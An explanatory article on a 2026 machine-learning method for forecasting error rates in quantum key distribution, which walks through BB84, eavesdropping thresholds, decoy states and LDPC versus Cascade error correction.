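# Machine learning to predict error rates in quantum key distribution: the 2026 work of NUST MISIS, HSE and QRate

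## What was announced, and what is quantum key distribution?

In February 2026, two Moscow universities, NUST MISIS and HSE University, and the Russian company QRate announced a machine learning method for predicting error rates in quantum key distribution. Quantum key distribution (QKD) lets two parties create a shared secret key, a string of random bits, by sending single quantum states of light. They can then use the key to encrypt ordinary messages. Anyone who measures the light on its way disturbs it, which causes some of the two parties' bits to disagree. Some bits also disagree when nobody is eavesdropping, because fibres and detectors are imperfect, so every QKD system has to correct errors before the key is usable. Correction is more efficient if the system knows roughly how many errors to expect in the next piece of key, which is what the new models predict.

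The fullest press account is NUST MISIS's *The Key to Security*. In it, Andrey Tayduganov, head of the university's Laboratory of Quantum Communications Theory, says the algorithm analyses a device's telemetry (measurements the device records as it runs) in real time and picks an error correction mode for each block of key. Denis Derkach, head of a big data laboratory at HSE, says the team validated the method on real experimental data, whereas researchers have tested most published approaches only in simulation. Alevtina Chernikova, rector of NUST MISIS, calls the work an important step toward scalable and practical quantum networks. None of the three gives a figure for the improvement.

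Nigmatullin, Borisov and colleagues (2025) published the research in *Physics of Particles and Nuclei* as *A Machine-Learning Approach to Quantum State Estimation*. They report significant gains in error correction efficiency over traditional methods, particularly when a device drifts out of calibration or its error rate varies erratically. The title is broader than the content, because physicists usually use "quantum state estimation" to mean reconstructing an unknown quantum state, while this team forecasts a single number, the error rate. The university's headline, which says scientists are strengthening cryptography "with a neural network", is also inaccurate, because the team concludes in the abstract that lightweight models, such as a running average combined with small decision trees, can outperform complex neural networks.

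### How BB84 makes a shared key

The team works with a version of BB84, the first QKD protocol, named after its inventors, Bennett and Brassard, and the year 1984. Their paper *Quantum cryptography* (1984, reissued 2020) called the sender Alice and the receiver Bob. The possible eavesdropper is now called Eve.

Alice encodes each bit in the polarisation of a photon, the direction in which its electric field oscillates. She has two settings, called bases. In the rectilinear setting, horizontal polarisation stands for 0 and vertical for 1. In the diagonal setting, 45 degrees stands for 0 and 135 degrees for 1. She picks the bit and the setting at random for every photon. Bob does not know which setting she chose, so he picks one at random too.

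If Alice's photon has polarisation angle α and Bob's filter is set at angle β, the photon passes with probability cos²(α − β). When the two settings match, the angles differ by 0 or 90 degrees and the outcome is certain, so Bob reads the correct bit. When the settings don't match, the angles differ by 45 degrees and cos² 45° = 1/2, so Bob's result is random. Measuring again does not help, because Bob's first measurement replaced Alice's polarisation with a new one. No one can copy the photon first and measure the copies either, because quantum mechanics rules out cloning an unknown state.

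Eight pulses are enough to show the procedure. R stands for rectilinear and D for diagonal.

| Pulse | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's bit | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Alice's setting | R | D | R | R | D | D | R | D |
| Polarisation sent | 90° | 45° | 0° | 90° | 135° | 45° | 90° | 45° |
| Bob's setting | R | R | R | D | D | R | D | D |
| Bob's result | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
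| Settings match? | yes | no | yes | no | yes | no | no | yes |
| Sifted key | 1 | | 0 | | 1 | | | 0 |

Bob announces over an ordinary public channel which settings he used, but not what he measured, and Alice tells him which settings match hers. They keep pulses 1, 3, 5 and 8 and discard the other four. This step is called sifting, and the remaining bits, here 1010, are the sifted key. Bob happened to get Alice's bit on pulses 4 and 6 despite using the wrong setting, but they discard those pulses because he has no way of knowing that. An eavesdropper on the public channel learns which pulses were kept and which setting Alice used for each, but not the bits.

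With random choices, about half of the detected photons survive sifting. Many more are lost in the fibre or missed by Bob's detectors. These losses slow key generation but do not count as errors.

### Why eavesdropping causes errors

Eve's simplest attack is to intercept every photon, measure it and send Bob a replacement. She does not know Alice's settings while the photons are in flight, so suppose she measures them all with the rectilinear setting. Alice used that setting on pulses 1 and 3, so Eve reads those bits correctly and sends Bob perfect substitutes. Alice used the diagonal setting on pulses 5 and 8, so Eve's results are random and her replacements are horizontal or vertical. When Bob measures these diagonally, his results are random too, and he gets the wrong bit half the time.

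So Eve has the wrong setting for half of the sifted bits, and half of those end up wrong, which gives an error rate of 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, or 25%. Alice and Bob should expect one of the four sifted bits in the example to disagree. Eve would cause the same error rate if she chose her settings at random.

Eve can cause fewer errors by intercepting fewer photons. Bennett and Brassard state that if any measurement of a photon in transit gives Eve an average of b bits of information about a key bit (b can be at most 1/2), it causes a disagreement with probability at least b/2. An Eve who intercepts one photon in ten learns an average of 0.05 bits per key bit and produces errors in 2.5% of the sifted key, which can be mistaken for ordinary noise. NUST MISIS writes in its announcement that an attempt at interception cannot go undetected, but Bennett and Brassard claimed only that eavesdropping on more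 than a few photons is unlikely to escape detection.

In their original scheme, Alice and Bob test for Eve by publicly comparing a random sample of the sifted bits, say a third. They discard the sample and use the remaining bits only if every compared bit agrees. Real hardware would almost never pass this test, so modern systems tolerate some errors and measure how many there are. The quantum bit error rate (QBER) is the fraction of sifted bits on which Alice and Bob disagree. The error correction system that preceded the new models, described in *Asymmetric Adaptive LDPC-Based Information Reconciliation for Industrial Quantum Key Distribution* (Borisov, Petrov and Tayduganov, 2022), processes sifted bits in blocks of 27,200. A QBER of 2% in one block means 544 wrong bits.

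Errors have many causes besides eavesdropping. *Rate Compatible Protocol for Information Reconciliation* (2010) lists two, the photon's interaction with its environment and imperfections in the device. For example, a fibre slowly changes the polarisation of the light inside it, so a photon sent as vertical arrives slightly tilted and Bob sometimes misreads it. A paper on using machine learning to compensate for this drift appeared in the same 2025 issue of Physics of Particles and Nuclei as the QBER article, and Derkach and his HSE colleague David Kagramanyan helped write both. Transmitters also lose their calibration or break down. Single-photon detectors sometimes fire when no photon has arrived, and half of those false counts give the wrong bit.

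These causes also make the error rate vary over time. In one run that Borisov and colleagues published, the QBER jumped from 2% to as much as 8% for a while, then came back down. A forecasting method has to handle such changes.

### Why no key survives above about 11%

Alice and Bob cannot tell whether Eve or the fibre caused an error. The safe assumption, used in security proofs, is that Eve caused them all. The QBER then determines how much secret key can remain.

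Shor and Preskill, in *Simple Proof of Security of the BB84 Quantum Key Distribution Protocol*, worked out the amount. For an error rate δ, the secret share of a long sifted key is

1 − 2H(δ), where H(δ) = −δ log₂ δ − (1 − δ) log₂(1 − δ).

H is the binary entropy, which measures how uncertain a yes-or-no event is. It is 0 when the outcome is certain and 1 for a fair coin. The formula subtracts H(δ) twice. To find his errors, Bob needs at least H(δ) bits of information from Alice for each bit of key, and because she sends them publicly, they no longer count as secret. The second H(δ) covers what Eve may have learned from the photons. In the proof, it is the information needed to correct "phase errors", the errors that would have appeared if Alice and Bob had used the other setting. When Eve measures in one setting, she causes errors in the other, so the phase error rate limits how much she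 can know. BB84 uses both settings at random, and the two error rates are equal.

Putting numbers into the formula shows how quickly the key shrinks:

| QBER | H(QBER) | Secret share of the sifted key |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.141 | 72% |
| 5% | 0.286 | 43% |
| 8% | 0.402 | 20% |
| 11% | 0.500 | 0% |

At an error rate of 11%, the two deductions leave no secret key. *A Generic Security Proof for Quantum Key Distribution* derives the same formula by a different method and gives 0.1100 as the error rate at which the key rate reaches zero.

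No secret key can be extracted at an error rate of 11%, well below the 25% caused by intercepting and resending every photon, because other attacks tell Eve more for each error she causes. With better equipment, she could let each photon interact with a small quantum system of her own, store these systems, listen to the public discussion and only then measure them together. *Advances in Quantum Cryptography* (2019) derives the limit of about 11% for this type of attack and notes that the most general attack allowed by quantum mechanics, in which Eve's equipment acts on all the signals jointly, leads to the same value.

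This limit applies when Alice and Bob process their data by the standard procedure, in which the correcting information flows one way. A survey also called *Quantum Cryptography* describes a protocol, published by Gottesman and Lo in 2003, in which Alice and Bob communicate in both directions and can tolerate a higher error rate. But Nikolopoulos and Alber showed in *Robustness of the BB84 quantum key distribution protocol against general coherent attacks* that at error rates between 25% and 75%, the data could always have come from unentangled states, from which no processing can distil a secret. The lower threshold, 25%, is also the error rate Eve causes by measuring everything.

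### Signal and decoy pulses

Shor and Preskill assumed a source that emits exactly one photon at a time. They noted that most experiments used weak laser pulses instead, and that they knew of no proof covering that case. A laser that averages less than one photon per pulse still emits some pulses with two or more. Eve can split one photon off such a pulse, let the rest travel on to Bob, and store hers until Alice and Bob announce their settings. She then measures it with the right setting and learns the bit without causing an error, so Alice and Bob cannot detect the attack from the QBER alone.

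Their remedy is to vary the brightness of the pulses at random. Signal pulses make the key, while decoy pulses of other brightness are used only to measure the channel. Eve can't tell whether a two-photon pulse is a signal or a decoy, so she has to treat both alike. But bright pulses contain several photons more often than dim ones do. If she blocks single photons and lets multi-photon pulses through, the share of pulses that Bob detects changes differently at each brightness, and comparing the detection rates reveals the attack. *Post-processing procedure for industrial quantum key distribution systems* (Kiktenko, Trushechkin and colleagues, 2016) describes a Russian industrial system that used three brightness levels, called signal, decoy and vacuum. A vacuum pulse contains practically no light, so whatever Bob detects during one is noise.

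Alice and Bob use these counts to calculate the smallest share of the key that can have come from single photons and the largest error rate that those photons can have had. Only the single-photon share adds to the secret key, but errors have to be corrected across the whole key, which uses up some of the secret bits. A real device therefore normally has to keep its error rate below the 11% that the ideal protocol tolerates.

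Decoy pulses have a second use that matters more for forecasting. Their bits never enter the key, so Alice can publish them and Bob can count his errors on them directly. Publishing the signal bits would give the key away. According to *QBER Forecasting*, the public code repository of the project's developer Roman Nigmatullin (rmnigm), the decoy error rates are available before error correction starts, but the signal error rate is not. The models use the decoy error rates to help predict the signal error rate.

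### From sifted key to secret key

After sifting, the remaining steps are ordinary computing. Alice and Bob first collect the sifted bits into a large block, because estimates from a small sample would have wide margins of error and they would have to shorten the key to allow for them. The 2022 system of Borisov and colleagues uses blocks of 1.36 million bits and divides each into 50 subblocks of 27,200 bits, because an error-correcting code for the whole block would be too slow.

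Error correction comes next. Alice sends Bob the results of many parity checks on a subblock. Each result tells him whether a certain group of her bits contains an even or odd number of ones, and he locates his errors by comparing her results with his own. The more results she sends, the more information she gives away. Alice and Bob then compare short fingerprints (hashes) of the corrected bits, because a decoder occasionally produces a wrong answer that satisfies all the checks. Kiktenko and colleagues use 50-bit hashes. In the 2022 system, Alice and Bob discard a subblock that they cannot correct within the time or number of attempts allowed.

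Alice and Bob learn the true QBER only after error correction, when they can compare the key before and after correction and count the changes. This is part of parameter estimation, the step in which they also calculate the decoy bounds. In the system of Kiktenko and colleagues, an error rate above the critical value triggers a warning of possible eavesdropping and stops the process. Otherwise, the last step is privacy amplification. Alice and Bob feed the corrected key into a randomly chosen hash function whose output is shorter than its input. They choose the output length so that Eve knows practically nothing about the result, whatever she may have learned from the photons or the public discussion.

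All of this takes place on a public channel. Eve may listen, but if she could alter messages, she could pose as Bob to Alice and as Alice to Bob. To prevent this, Alice and Bob attach tags to their messages, which they compute from a small secret they already share. In this sense, QKD extends an existing secret. Kiktenko and colleagues set aside up to 15% of the new key for tags in later rounds.

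Alice and Bob learn the error rate of the subblock only by correcting it. But before they correct it, Alice has to decide how many parity checks to send, so she needs a forecast of the error rate.

### How the work came about, and where it stands

The new models began as a student project. MIEM HSE, the university's institute of electronics and mathematics, lists it as under way since 10 March 2023, less than three months after the 2022 paper came out. Derkach initiated and led the project, and Nigmatullin, then an HSE student, was the developer. It aimed to predict the error rate of the next piece of key from the rates of earlier pieces, the decoy error rates and a theoretical model. It also aimed to detect sudden jumps in the error rate early enough to adapt the error-correcting code. The published work follows that plan closely, although it relies more on learning from data than on theory.

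Nigmatullin (2024) presented the first public results on 22 October 2024 in *An approach to quantum channel state estimation based on machine learning models*, a fifteen-minute talk at a computational physics conference in Yerevan. The slides, which Nigmatullin, Borisov and colleagues (2024) published under the same title, cover tests on real transmitters, with a significant gain in one experiment and none in another. The journal article grew out of this conference. The Joint Institute for Nuclear Research, which publishes the journal, announced the issue on 28 November 2025 in *Review of Particles & Nuclei journal, #6 (Vol. 56) 2025* (2025), a notice that lists the article among the Yerevan papers. The article begins on page 1548 of the English edition and is about seven pages long.

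Press coverage began on 6 February 2026, more than fifteen months after the talk. Newspapers reported the work as a new development, based on publicity for a short conference paper.

Seven people wrote the article. Nigmatullin, Kagramanyan, Artem Ryzhikov and Derkach belong to HSE. Nikolay Borisov, Bella Meretukova and Tayduganov list both NUST MISIS and QRate as affiliations, and Borisov and Tayduganov also wrote the 2022 paper. The "Quantum Internet" project at NUST MISIS funded the work under the Russian science ministry's Priority 2030 programme (project K1-2022-027). According to Chernikova, one of the project's main aims is to turn laboratory quantum technology into exportable products.

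QRate makes such products. ICT.Moscow's *A Pilot Quantum Network with Open Access Launched in Moscow* (2021) reported that the company's equipment distributed keys in a network between NUST MISIS and another Moscow university, MTUCI. It generated up to 30 kilobits of key per second, enough to supply more than ten high-speed encryptors.

On the public evidence, the forecasting models are a research prototype that has worked on real hardware. No known public source confirms that they now run inside QRate's devices. NUST MISIS does not mention use in a product, and neither do the authors in their abstract or slides. Derkach calls the method "directly applicable to specific physical setups", which describes a possible use. In the code repository, rmnigm describes the contents as "only research code" and mentions a separate set of prototype services for running the models. The slides show that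 the team connected services of this kind to real transmitters for its experiments.

In the NUST MISIS announcement, Tayduganov said that the algorithm chooses the error correction mode for each block of key, and that the amount of auxiliary information Alice and Bob exchange slows and weakens the process. *New Algorithm for Improving the Reliability of Quantum Communication*, published by www1.ru, misstates what the method does. It says that predicting the error rate allows the researchers to choose the best block size, and that smaller blocks slow the process down and expose it to attackers. The 2022 paper supports Tayduganov's account, since Borisov and colleagues fixed the subblock at 27,200 bits and used the forecast error rate to determine which correcting code to apply to it.

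## How are errors in the key corrected, and what does it cost?

A subblock of 27,200 bits with a QBER of 2% contains 544 errors. Bob uses the results of Alice's parity checks to find them. Each result, called a parity, is 0 if a group of her bits contains an even number of ones and 1 if it contains an odd number. A list of parities is called a syndrome.

### Finding one error among seven bits

The Hamming code uses three parity checks to find one error among seven bits. *A Tutorial on Practical QKD Post-Processing Algorithms Using a GUI-Based Simulation Framework* (Nath, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes Winnow, a QKD protocol that corrects short blocks of key in this way. In the table below, a 1 in a check's row means the check includes that bit. The three rows of ones and zeros form the parity-check matrix, H.

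| | Bit 1 | Bit 2 | Bit 3 | Bit 4 | Bit 5 | Bit 6 | Bit 7 | Alice's parity | Bob's parity | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's key | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | | | |
| Bob's key | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | | | |
| Check 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Check 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Check 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Check 1 covers bits 1, 3, 5 and 7. In Alice's key these are 1, 1, 0 and 1, which add up to 3, so the parity is 1. Her other two parities are 0, and she sends Bob the syndrome 100. In symbols, s_A = Hx_A (mod 2), where x_A is her key. Bob does the same with his key and gets s_B = 111. He adds the two syndromes modulo 2 and gets 011, so their parities agree on check 1 and disagree on checks 2 and 3. If only one bit is wrong, it must be in checks 2 and 3 but not in check 1. Bit 6 is the only such bit,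 so Bob flips it.

The method works for any key, and Scarinzi, Orsucci and colleagues (2025), in *Optimization of Information Reconciliation for Decoy-State Quantum Key Distribution*, give the algebra in one line:

s_A + s_B = H(x_A + x_B) = He (mod 2)

Here e is the error pattern, a string with a 1 wherever the two keys differ. The key itself drops out of the equation, so Bob only has to find an e that produces the sum he calculated. In the example, e is 0000010, so the product He is the sixth column of the matrix. All seven columns are different, so each single error gives a different sum. A sum of 000 means no error.

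Three parities can distinguish eight cases, which the code assigns to "no error" and the seven single errors. If bits 3 and 6 were both wrong, their columns, 110 and 011, would add up to 101, the column of bit 5. Bob would then flip bit 5 and have three errors.

Eve hears the parities too. If she knew nothing about the key beforehand, Alice's syndrome narrows the possible seven-bit keys from 128 to 16, which leaves four of the original seven bits of secrecy. The code rate R is the fraction that remains, here 4/7.

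### What changes with 32,000 bits

Short blocks waste parities because most of the blocks contain no errors, while a few contain more than the code can correct. In a long block, the share of wrong bits stays closer to the average. The 2022 system of Borisov and colleagues therefore corrects frames of 32,000 bits, using low-density parity-check (LDPC) codes. With the R = 0.8 code, H has 32,000 columns and 6,400 rows, one for each parity.

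"Low density" means that H consists almost entirely of zeros. The team took the layout of its codes from *Efficient reconciliation protocol for discrete-variable quantum key distribution* (Elkouss, Leverrier and colleagues, 2009). In their R = 0.8 design, each check covers 29 or 30 bits, each bit belongs to between 2 and 26 checks, and fewer than one in a thousand entries of H is a 1.

Bob still has to solve He = s_A + s_B, but he can no longer look up the answer in a column. An enormous number of error patterns satisfy the equation, and he finds the most probable one by belief propagation, a method that repeatedly revises the odds for each bit. Kiktenko, Trushechkin and colleagues describe the steps in *Symmetric blind information reconciliation for quantum key distribution* (2016).

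The decoder starts by giving every key bit the same odds of being right, based on the estimated QBER q. It stores these odds as a logarithm, log((1 − q)/q), which is about 3.9 for a QBER of 2%. For each check, it then calculates what the check implies about each of its bits, given the current odds for the others. If Alice's and Bob's parities disagree and all the other bits look reliable, the remaining bit is probably wrong. If several of the others are doubtful, the check provides very little evidence. The decoder adds up the evidence from all of a bit's checks, updates the odds and repeats the process. It succeeds when its estimate of e satisfies all 6,400 parities. In the version of Kiktenko and colleagues, decoding ends in failure when the decoder's average confidence stops growing.

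This is also why the checks have to be sparse. A check on thousands of bits would always include many doubtful ones, so Bob would learn almost nothing from it about any single bit.

Borisov and colleagues made two practical changes. Before decoding, Alice and Bob shuffle the bits in the same pseudo-random order, so that a burst of errors spreads across the frame. The decoder also uses a faster approximation of the odds calculation, because the exact one is too slow. Bob still does nearly all the computation, while Alice only adds up bits. The team wanted this imbalance because it hopes that a future transmitter could be a card inside an ordinary personal computer, with one powerful receiver serving many users.

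### The least that Alice can disclose

To correct a long key of n bits with error rate q, Bob needs at least n × h₂(q) bits of help, where h₂ is the binary entropy in Shor and Preskill's formula. This minimum is called the Shannon limit, after Claude Shannon, whose information theory it comes from. It applies because the errors can be arranged in roughly 2 to the power n × h₂(q) ways, and the syndrome has to be long enough to distinguish between them. At a QBER of 2%, h₂ is 0.1414, so a subblock of 27,200 bits needs at least 3,847 bits of help.

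The correction efficiency, f_EC, is the number of bits disclosed divided by this minimum, so the ideal value is 1. For a code without any adjustment, f_EC = (1 − R)/h₂(q). The R = 0.8 code always discloses 20% of the frame, however many errors there are. Elkouss and colleagues calculated that a very long code of this design can correct error rates up to 2.98%, where f_EC would be 1.03. At 2% it is 1.41, because Alice sends the same number of parities for fewer errors.

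A code with R = 0.85 would disclose less, but its threshold of 1.99% is slightly too low for a QBER of 2%. With a fixed set of codes, efficiency therefore follows a sawtooth pattern. It is good just below each code's threshold, then worsens as the error rate falls, until the next code can be used. The 2022 system has nine codes, from R = 0.5 to R = 0.9 in steps of 0.05, and adds filler bits to even out these changes in efficiency.

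### Punctured and shortened bits

Each 32,000-bit frame contains 27,200 bits of key and 4,800 bits of filler. The filler is of two types, and Alice and Bob both know its positions.

Alice and Bob generate punctured bits randomly and independently, so Bob doesn't initially know Alice's values. Suppose that bit 1 of the seven-bit example is punctured. Only check 1 includes it, so Alice's first parity is now random and reveals nothing about the other six bits. She still sends three parities, but only two of them reveal information about the key. Puncturing also weakens the code, because with checks 2 and 3 alone, Bob can't tell an error in bit 2 from an error in bit 3.

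Shortened bits do the opposite, because Alice and Bob set them to values they both know, which Eve may also know. If bit 3 is shortened, the three parities cover only six uncertain bits, so the code can correct a higher error rate, but Alice discloses more information per bit of key.

Alice and Bob can tune one code to a range of error rates by changing the mix. Elkouss, Martínez-Mateo and Martín (2010), in *Secure rate-adaptive reconciliation*, proved that, apart from a small security allowance, Eve learns no more when filler is used than she would from a code made for the adjusted rate. Kiktenko and colleagues likewise subtract one bit from the leakage for every punctured bit. They choose the punctured positions so that no check contains more than one of them.

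### One frame in numbers

With p punctured bits, s shortened bits and d bits disclosed later, Borisov and colleagues define the efficiency as

f_EC = (syndrome length − p + d) / ((frame length − p − s) × h₂(QBER))

They aim for 1.15 on the first attempt, a value they found by trial to work best, and choose p to match:

p = frame length × (1 − R) − 1.15 × subblock length × h₂(QBER), rounded up

The rest of the filler is shortened. If Alice and Bob expect a QBER of 2%, and that turns out to be right, the frame looks like this:

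| Quantity | Calculation | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Syndrome | 32,000 × 0.2 | 6,400 |
| Punctured bits | 6,400 − 1.15 × 27,200 × 0.1414 | 1,976 |
| Shortened bits | 4,800 − 1,976 | 2,824 |
| Disclosed about the key | 6,400 − 1,976 | 4,424 |
| Shannon limit | 27,200 × 0.1414 | 3,847 |

Dividing 4,424 bits by the Shannon limit of 3,847 gives an f_EC of 1.15, compared with 1.41 for the same code without filler. The extra 577 bits are a safety margin, because real codes are imperfect and the number of errors varies from frame to frame. The adjusted code rate is 1 − 4,424/27,200, or about 0.84, which is not one of the nine rates in the set.

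### When the first attempt fails

Sometimes the margin is too small and the decoder does not find a solution. Bob then tells Alice, and she reveals the values of some punctured bits. Bob knew least about these bits, so learning their values makes the parities that contain them useful, and he tries again. Each revealed value counts as disclosed information and adds to d. If Alice runs out of punctured bits, she starts revealing bits of the key itself.

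In round k, the 2022 system reveals a number of bits equal to the gap between the current f_EC and a target of 1.15 + 0.03k, multiplied by the expected number of errors in a frame. For the frame above, the first three extra rounds reveal about 19, 35 and 49 bits, and f_EC rises from 1.15 to 1.18. The steps are small at first, so a frame that only just failed needs few extra bits. But each round takes time, and Bob has only a few milliseconds per frame before he and Alice give up on it.

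Extra rounds come from an older method, blind reconciliation, which starts with all the filler punctured and does not need a precise error estimate. Borisov and colleagues tested a version that reveals 480 bits per round. At a QBER of 2% and R = 0.8, its first attempt would disclose 6,400 − 4,800 = 1,600 bits about the key. That is less than half the Shannon limit, so it would normally need at least five extra rounds.

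Kiktenko and colleagues improved on the blind method by having both parties decode. After a failure, they exchange the bits whose decoded values are least certain, wherever they are in the frame. In simulations, this improved efficiency by about 10% and reduced the number of requests by about 30%, but it requires Alice to have a powerful computer. Borisov and colleagues found that their one-sided scheme came close to the two-sided one at error rates above about 2%, and that its f_EC was at most 5% higher below that.

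### How much key is lost

The frame error rate (FER) is the share of frames that cannot be corrected. In tests on QRate's devices, with 45,000 frames at each level of signal loss, the 2022 scheme had a FER below 0.1%. The blind schemes reached 10% at the highest loss, equivalent to 100 km of fibre.

FER and f_EC pull against each other. If Alice discloses less, f_EC improves but more frames fail. Both appear in the team's formula for the length of the secret key, given here with the brackets of Borisov and colleagues:

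ℓ_sec ≈ ℓ_block × (1 − FER) × { κ₁ × [1 − h₂(E₁)] − f_EC × h₂(E_μ) }

ℓ_block is the length of the whole block. κ₁ and E₁ are the bounds that Alice and Bob calculate from the decoy pulses: the smallest single-photon share of the key and the largest error rate within it. E_μ is the QBER of the signal pulses. The first term in the curly brackets is what Eve cannot have learned from the photons, and the second is what Alice disclosed during correction. *Quantum Key Distribution with Imperfections* (2026), a review of security proofs, gives the general rule in the same form: Eve's uncertainty about Alice's bits, minus the bits disclosed, minus a small security allowance.

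With perfect single photons, equal error rates, ideal correction and no failures, the formula reduces to Shor and Preskill's 1 − 2h₂. Keeping everything else ideal and changing only f_EC shows what inefficient correction costs:

| QBER | Secret share at f_EC = 1 | At f_EC = 1.15 | At f_EC = 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 72% | 70% | 66% |
| 5% | 43% | 38% | 31% |
| 8% | 20% | 14% | 3% |

At an error rate of 2%, even poor correction uses up only a few per cent of the key, but at 8%, an f_EC of 1.4 leaves almost none of it. The highest tolerable error rate also drops, from 11% with ideal correction to about 9.9% at f_EC = 1.15. Real devices lose more of the key than the table shows, because κ₁ is below 1.

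A failed frame loses more key than an inefficient one because all of its bits are discarded. In the ideal case at a 2% error rate, one more failed frame in every hundred reduces the key by about as much as raising f_EC by 0.05. A safety margin is therefore worth some loss of efficiency.

### Cascade, the main alternative

Gilles Brassard and Louis Salvail published Cascade, an alternative to LDPC codes, in the 1990s. It finds errors through a long series of parity comparisons. Alice and Bob divide the key into blocks of about 0.73/QBER bits, which is 36 bits at a QBER of 2%, and compare the parity of each block. If the parities differ, the block contains an odd number of errors. Alice and Bob then split the block in half, compare the parity of one half to find which half has an odd number of errors, and keep halving that part until a single bit is left. For 36 bits, this takes at most six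 steps.

Parity checks miss errors in blocks that have an even number of them, so Alice and Bob shuffle the key, divide it into blocks twice as long and repeat the procedure. Each error they now find also belonged to a block in an earlier pass, and correcting it changes that block's parity. A block that seemed error-free because it had two errors now has one, so they can search it again. One correction can set off a chain of others, which gives the protocol its name.

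Cascade's drawback is that it needs many messages, because each halving of a block depends on the answer to the previous one. Winnow, which is based on the Hamming code, needs only three messages per pass, but Elkouss and colleagues report that it is less efficient than Cascade at error rates below 10%. An LDPC code needs only one message if the first decoding attempt succeeds.

In 2009, Elkouss and colleagues found that their nine LDPC codes were also always more efficient than Cascade above a QBER of 5%, and that a larger set could be more efficient above 2%. Later versions of Cascade disclose much less information, so that comparison is out of date. In *Performance of Cascade and LDPC-codes for Information Reconciliation*, Mueller, De Lazzari and colleagues (2024) compared an improved Cascade with LDPC codes on a working industrial system from the Italian company QTI. They ran the system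 for about 27 hours with the temperature control switched off, so that the error rate would change, and used frames of 65,536 bits.

| Live test on the QTI system | Cascade | LDPC with extra rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Mean f_EC | 1.036 | 1.166 |
| Mean messages per frame | 446 | 3.14 |

Cascade was clearly more efficient, and Mueller and colleagues recommend it wherever it is fast enough. It was fast enough on their system. The two devices were 40 km apart, which light in fibre covers in about 0.2 milliseconds, so 446 messages spend roughly 0.09 seconds in transit, while collecting the bits for one frame took almost ten seconds. Cascade can also be fast on powerful hardware if it works on many blocks at once. *High performance reconciliation for practical quantum key distribution* reports 570 megabits per second at an efficiency of 1.038, and up to 86 megabits per second on small embedded processors.

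The case for LDPC codes is strongest when the public channel is slow or has little capacity. In simulations by Mueller and colleagues, Cascade's throughput fell by about 60% when the one-way delay rose from 1 to 5 milliseconds. Scarinzi and colleagues prefer LDPC codes for satellites, where a round trip takes tens of milliseconds and a pass lasts only a few minutes. The Moscow team also had limited channels in mind, and the few milliseconds it allows per frame would be too short to exchange hundreds of messages over 40 km.

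The team's scheme starts at an f_EC of 1.15 and extra rounds can only raise it, so it cannot match Cascade's 1.036. In the ideal case at a QBER of 2%, Cascade would leave about 2% more secret key.

Cascade is also less sensitive than LDPC codes to a wrong estimate of the error rate. When Mueller and colleagues gave it an estimate that was off by up to four percentage points, f_EC stayed below 1.2. With LDPC codes, errors of a similar size raised f_EC to as much as 3.

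## Why must the error rate be guessed in advance, and how was that done before?

Alice chooses a code and a mix of filler bits before she calculates the syndrome. Both choices depend on the error rate of a subblock that Bob has not yet corrected. *Preparing a commercial quantum key distribution system for certification against implementation loopholes* (Makarov, Abrikosov and colleagues, 2023) describes a prototype that QRate built in 2021. In that prototype, the syndrome length, the number of punctured bits and the number of bits revealed in extra rounds all depend on the forecast QBER.

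### The cost of a wrong forecast

Suppose Alice and Bob aim for an f_EC of 1.15, as in the 2022 system, but their forecast is off by one percentage point.

| Forecast QBER | True QBER | Bits disclosed at first | Shannon limit | f_EC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 4,424 | 3,847 | 1.15 |
| 2% | 3% | 4,424 | 5,287 | 0.84 |
| 3% | 2% | 6,081 | 3,847 | 1.58 |

If Alice and Bob forecast an error rate of 2% and the actual rate is 3%, Alice sends fewer bits than the theoretical minimum of 5,287, so they should expect the first attempt to fail. Extra rounds may still save the subblock, but the early ones reveal only a few dozen bits each, and under the 2022 rule it takes twelve of them just to pass the minimum. Real codes need more than that, and Bob has only a few milliseconds. If he runs out of time, they discard a subblock that would have produced about 15,800 bits of secret key with perfect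 single photons.

If they forecast 3% and the actual rate is 2%, Bob should succeed at the first attempt, but Alice will have disclosed 1,657 more bits than with a correct forecast, about 9% of the secret key in the ideal case. Forecasting too high therefore usually does less harm than forecasting too low. Mueller and colleagues reached the same conclusion for both Cascade and LDPC codes when they fixed the true QBER and varied the estimate.

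Smaller forecasting mistakes matter too, especially when the error rate is low. The 15% safety margin is gone once the forecast falls below about 1.7% for a true QBER of 2%, or below 6.6% for a true QBER of 8%. Borisov and colleagues also found in simulations that the codes used at low error rates, with R of 0.75 or more, need the most precise forecasts.

### Revealing a sample of the key

Traditionally, the two parties estimate the QBER by publicly comparing a random sample of the sifted key and then discarding it, as in the original BB84 test for eavesdropping. A larger sample gives a more accurate estimate but leaves less of the key to use.

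Treeviriyanupab and Zhang (2024), in *Efficient Integration of Rate-Adaptive Reconciliation with Syndrome-Based Error Estimation and Subblock Confirmation*, simulated error estimation by sampling with 64,800-bit keys. At a QBER of 2%, a 5% sample used up 3,240 bits and gave a root-mean-square error of 0.24 percentage points. Doubling the sample reduced the error only to 0.17 points.

A 10% sample of a 27,200-bit subblock is 2,720 bits. With perfect single photons and a QBER of 2%, those bits would have yielded about 1,900 bits of secret key. Alice and Bob would lose less by skipping the sample and wrongly forecasting a QBER of 3%.

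### Using the previous block

Error correction provides an exact error count, as *Practical issues in decoy-state quantum key distribution* (2017) points out, so Alice and Bob need not give up a sample. The count comes too late to help correct that block, but it can serve as the forecast for the next one.

The Russian industrial system that Kiktenko and colleagues described in 2016 averaged the error rates of 256 short blocks and used the result in the next round of correction. Blocks whose correction failed had no known error rate, so the system counted each as 50%, the worst case. This was safe but could badly inflate the average. In their later paper on symmetric blind reconciliation, Kiktenko and colleagues give an example in which such a rule produced an estimate of 3.4% when the QBER was about 1.9%. With 256 blocks, eight failures are enough to raise the estimate that much.

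When there are no failures, the previous block's error rate can predict the next one very well. In the 27-hour test on the QTI system, Mueller and colleagues used each frame's QBER as the forecast for the next frame. The forecast was off by less than half a percentage point almost all the time, even without temperature control.

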